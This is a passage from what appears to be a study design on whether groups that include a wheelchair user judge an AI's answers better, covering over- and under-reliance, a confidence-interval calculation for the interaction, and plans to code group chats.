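If groups with a wheelchair user had the same advantage on both tasks, that would suggest the wheelchair users were more careful or assertive in general, not that their experience helped. Groups can be more cautious without judging the answers any better. For example, groups with a wheelchair user might accept 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, while the other groups accept 80% and 40%. Over-reliance would then be 10 percentage points lower, but under-reliance would be 10 points higher.

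If the difference between the two tasks were the same in both kinds of group, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction would extend about 0.35 standard deviations on either side of zero. This would rule out an interaction of half a standard deviation, but not one inside the interval.

The wheelchair users might also catch more of the AI's errors in private without improving their groups' answers. That result would count against the hypothesis too, which is about how groups use lived experience. The coded chats would then show whether the wheelchair users kept their doubts to themselves or raised them and were outvoted.
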